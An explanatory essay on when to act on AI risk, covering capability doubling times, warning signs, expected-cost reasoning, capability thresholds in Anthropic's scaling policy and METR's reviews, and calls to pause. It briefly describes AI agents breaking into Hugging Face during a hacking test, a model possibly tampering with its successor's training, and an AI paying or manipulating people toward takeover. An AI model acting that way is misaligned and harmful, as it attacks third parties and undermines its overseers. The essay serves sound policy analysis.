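AI keeps improving while a measure is being put in place. If a measure needs three years to take effect and time horizons double every four months, they will grow 512-fold in that time. If they double every seven months, they will grow about 35-fold. Suppose the best models can do a 40-hour task on the day a government decides to act. When the measure takes effect, the best models will be able to do tasks of about ten working years on the faster trend, or eight and a half working months on the slower one. Time horizons may not mean much at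 such lengths, and either trend could slow. But a safeguard that is barely adequate for the models of 2026 would probably be inadequate by then.

Suppose a measure takes three years to prepare and has to be ready when AI can do month-long tasks. On the faster trend, someone has to decide on it when AI can do about 20 minutes of programming, which doesn't look like an emergency. On the slower trend, someone has to decide when AI can do 4.7-hour tasks.

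Nobody knows when a dangerous capability will arrive, so a measure may not be ready in time. Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. A measure that takes one year to put in place has a 10% chance of being late if work starts in January 2027, and a 30% chance if work starts a year later. For a measure that takes three years, the same delay raises the chance from 42% to 50%. The delay does more harm to the one-year measure because it leaves people unprotected in 2028, when the capability is more likely to arrive than in any of the other three years.

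Acting too late matters more when people can't repair the damage afterwards. A company can't undo the theft of its model's parameters, and nobody can recall a model whose parameters are free to download. Regulators made cars and aircraft safer largely by learning from crashes, but nobody could learn from a first existential catastrophe.

### Whether a warning will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will make it generally acceptable to worry about AGI. The essay starts with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students alone in the room reported the smoke 75% of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38% of the time. In the groups, each person saw the others staying calm and stayed calm too.

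Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because when it goes off everyone knows at once that they can leave without looking foolish. He argues that AI has no equivalent, because people can explain away each new ability as less impressive than it sounds.

Experts close to a breakthrough may not expect it either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother achieved it two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first reactor. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who wait for a signal will, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

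The events of 2026 support part of this. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack didn't produce agreement about the danger, even though an AI system attacking a real company sounds like the warning people were waiting for. Cotra considers METR's November report on Anthropic a much bigger reason to revise one's view of AI risk than the attack. But that report rests on an uncertain estimate of how fast one company's models are improving, which makes it a poor basis for widespread agreement.

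Yudkowsky's argument is less convincing if taken to mean that evidence can't change minds, since several forecasters changed their predicted dates within days of METR's report. But they had been following the subject closely, and a government needs agreement among far more people to act.

Outsiders also see the evidence late. Results from unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz explains that someone could still argue this from public models alone. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and time horizons double every four months, the best public systems always have half the time horizon of the best internal ones. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the company before any release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

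### Two versions of the same dilemma

More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, AI advances rapidly while evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them emerges slowly. Governments that act early may choose measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected.

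Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the biological risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads. It could have redirected the industry, but it did not know to worry about smog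 or suburbs.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse and do little harm if they prove wrong, rather than early government control of everything. His advice supports early measures such as keeping records and letting outsiders inspect models, and counts against early rules that would be hard to repeal.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe that does 100 units of damage. Early measures cost 3 units and would reduce the expected damage in that case from 100 to 60. Waiting requires no spending at first, and if a warning comes in time, people can still take the same measures at the same cost.

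| | AI is dangerous (10%) | AI is not dangerous (90%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 63 | 3 | 9.0 |
| Wait, and no warning comes in time | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of a timely warning | 81.5 | 0 | 8.2 |

In this example, waiting is better than acting now if the chance of a timely warning is above about 27%. The case for acting now therefore depends on the fire-alarm argument. Someone who accepts the 10% risk but expects a good warning should wait.

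Changing the other inputs can also reverse the result. If no warning will come, acting now is worthwhile only if the risk is above 7.5% or, with the risk held at 10%, only if the measures cost less than 4. If the measures cost 0.3 and had the same effect, anyone who put the risk above 0.75% should want them immediately.

A person who puts the risk at 1% should be willing to pay up to 0.4 for this protection, and one who puts it at 25% should be willing to pay up to 10. Both can support measures that cost less than 0.4, but they have no reason to agree on a long halt to AI development, which would cost far more.

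*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares arguments for making extinction from AI a global priority to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs any ordinary sacrifice that belief in God requires, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that way about AI. But the loss in the table is finite, so the probabilities still matter, and waiting is the better choice whenever the risk is low enough or a warning is likely enough.

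### Whether risk estimates can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using such probabilities at all. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by counting past impacts or by using physics to calculate orbits. *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) argues that extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

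A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe, because scoring rules barely penalize errors about rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that happen once in 10,000 times. This hundredfold error adds only about 0.0001 to the average penalty on those questions, whereas always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 per question. A forecaster could therefore rank first in forecasting contests while greatly overestimating or underestimating the chance of catastrophe.

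Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes people reasons they could reasonably accept when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't such a reason.

The objection works well against expensive measures, because published estimates of the risk run from far below 7.5% to far above it, and a government can't use them to determine whether the risk exceeds that threshold. The objection works less well against cheap measures, which a government can justify without settling on a number. It would only have to reject the claim that the risk is negligible, and people who are confident of that claim have no better method for estimating rare events than people who are worried. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favor policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

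### Whether there is plenty of time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. People are slowest to adopt a new technology where mistakes could kill someone. Intelligence also doesn't automatically give a system power, because people decide what it may control. On this view, societies will have time to respond to problems as they appear, and trying to keep AI in a few hands would make things worse by concentrating power. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, such as through better cyber defenses, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

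This is probably right about hospitals and banks. It is less reassuring about AI research, where a company can start using a new model within days to develop the next one, without waiting for customers or regulators. A supporter could reply that faster progress on well-specified tasks still doesn't give AI systems power over anyone. But building resilience also takes time, so this view supports starting that work early. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose restricting who can build and use AI.

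Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) made a stronger version of the argument for waiting. It accepted that a superintelligent system could be extremely dangerous but held that there was "still plenty of time", so researchers and governments should mostly work on more urgent harms. One reason it gave was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Sixteen months later, METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of a rough doubling of Anthropic's pace. The absence of such evidence in 2025 was a poor reason to expect a long wait, though METR's judgment doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

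### Waiting for named checkpoints

Some people who want to wait name the developments they are waiting for. Richards and colleagues point out that AI systems depend on people to mine metals, build chips and run power plants. A superintelligent system would have a reason to keep people alive until robots could do all that work, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each large step toward a fully automated economy would therefore be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. Giving AI systems autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction would be another.

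The researcher Oren Etzioni made a similar proposal in 2020, likening early signs to the canaries that miners used to detect poisonous gas. The signs included fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He argued that if they started to appear, there would still be time to prepare.

This is much better than waiting for an unspecified warning, because other people can check whether the event has happened. But a canary helps only if it collapses early enough. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that people should worry much sooner if human-level AI might follow soon after the canaries. The events can also be ambiguous. For example, driverless taxis have carried passengers since 2020, but only in some cities, so it's hard to say whether or when that canary collapsed.

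The checkpoints also rest on the assumption that AI needs robots to be dangerous. An AI system could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Richards and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognize manipulation, as companies do with phishing emails. That would help against scams, but less against an AI that seems to be an ordinary employer and pays on time. AI could also take over AI research while factories and shops still look much as they do now.

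People can also pass a checkpoint without stopping to decide whether to continue. Richards and colleagues count the expansion of AI infrastructure as a checkpoint because "data centers do not build themselves". The largest cloud companies are now spending nearly $700 billion a year on AI, and no government has treated this as a time to make that decision.

### Bad rules and false alarms

Acting early can do harm. Richards and colleagues point out that governments can pass only so many laws, and that researchers and the public have limited attention. Effort spent on hypothetical dangers may leave less for helping people whom AI is already harming through surveillance or biased decisions. They also warn that restricting open models to prevent a rogue system could make it harder to inspect AI or to stop monopolies.

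Early rules can also target the wrong thing. In October 2023, an American executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A rule based on training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. The mistake would have done little harm, because the order mostly required reports and the next president could revoke it, which he did in January 2025. A ban based on the same measure would have done more harm.

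The American swine flu program of 1976 is a more serious warning. Officials feared a pandemic after an outbreak at an army base, and doctors vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine caused a nerve disorder in roughly one in 100,000 recipients, and the government stopped the program within months. The episode damaged trust in later vaccination campaigns.

False alarms are hard to avoid when a danger is unlikely. If 10% of models are dangerous, and an alarm sounds for 90% of those and 20% of the others, two-thirds of the alarms will be false. Each alarm may still be worth heeding, because it raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 33%. But after several false alarms, people may ignore the next one. The best answer seems to be to respond first with something inexpensive, such as more testing, and save drastic measures for stronger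 evidence.

### Thresholds and safety margins

Conditional commitments put that answer into practice. A company states in advance which safeguards it will adopt if a model reaches a certain capability. People can then agree on what should happen at that point even if they disagree about when it will come.

The threshold has to be lower than the dangerous level, because safeguards take time to build and tests happen only occasionally. If capability grows steadily, the highest safe trigger is:

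trigger = dangerous level / 2^((lead time + time between tests) / doubling time)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete month-long tasks (167 hours of work), safeguards take 12 months, and the company tests its models every 6 months. The company then has to start work on safeguards when time horizons reach 7.4 hours if they double every four months, or 28 hours if they double every seven months. Both triggers fall within METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, so even with a clear rule, people would have argued about whether the model had reached them.

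In practice, Anthropic found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. When it couldn't tell whether a model had passed one, it adopted the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

Tests can also become too easy to show that a model is below a threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

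### Anthropic's research threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for automated research that a company's models can meet in either of two ways. They could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Or Anthropic could observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely.

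If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate it would grow 81-fold.

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's reasoning twice. METR agreed with the company's February 2026 risk report that the danger from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The report's argument had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests had since saturated, and it still rated the risk as low but with less confidence.

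In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public report would have informed readers better if it had put the speed-up at roughly two instead of below two. In a securities filing from the same week as METR's review, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already met it.

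The threshold worked as an early warning, in that METR thought it had plausibly been reached while the danger was still low. Because Anthropic had written down a specific condition, outsiders could also argue about whether its models met it.

But the warning was slow. METR published its judgment 113 days after July 15, about as long as time horizons were taking to double. METR's range for the pace also runs from 1.3 to 3, which puts the threshold of exactly 2 near the middle. Anthropic decides whether its own models have met the condition, although admitting that they have could hurt the company.

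Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior and outside review. The policy also describes what every frontier developer should do at this threshold, such as making a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals and that even powerful states couldn't steal them. Anthropic does not promise to meet those standards if other developers don't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause if capabilities far outpaced safety research.

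As a possible improvement, the policy mentions adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder safeguards. If the first threshold were 1.3 times the old pace, for example, the company could already have been preparing while people argued about whether the pace had doubled.

### Calls to slow down

Slowing AI development would give every other safeguard more time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. His first concern was AI's growing role in building its successors. Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and security are in a much better state. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on track to align it. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

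A slowdown helps most when people use the extra time. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away and the necessary safeguards will take 18. A six-month pause would let the safeguards be ready in time only if work on them continued at full speed throughout. Halving the pace of capability progress would delay the capability to 24 months, 6 months after the safeguards were ready. Either approach would also delay useful medicines and scientific results, which is a real drawback even if the danger is real.

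The main objection is that one company can't slow the industry. Anthropic explains its weaker commitments by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a good argument against a lasting pause by one company, but not against the joint pause that Lifland and colleagues propose. Anthropic has also promised to follow some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing so. That confidence would require inspections, and no international system for them exists.

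### Plans for both short and long timelines

Nobody can yet tell whether AI will take over AI research in 2027 or much later. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later and has no fallback. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well.

A five-year research program on computer security fails the first test if it is a government's only plan. A campaign group that spends all its money in 2027 on warnings that the end is months away fails the second test, because it would have no money or credibility left in 2029. A government could avoid both problems by starting the five-year program now while also preparing emergency powers to halt a training run. Lawmakers would have to renew those powers every year.

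Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies is useful whether dangerous models arrive soon or years from now. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would work at the company with access similar to an employee's, according to a Korean-language summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). These staff may learn of a dangerous model months before the public does if one appears in 2027, and if none appears until 2035, they will have had years to learn what normal progress looks like.
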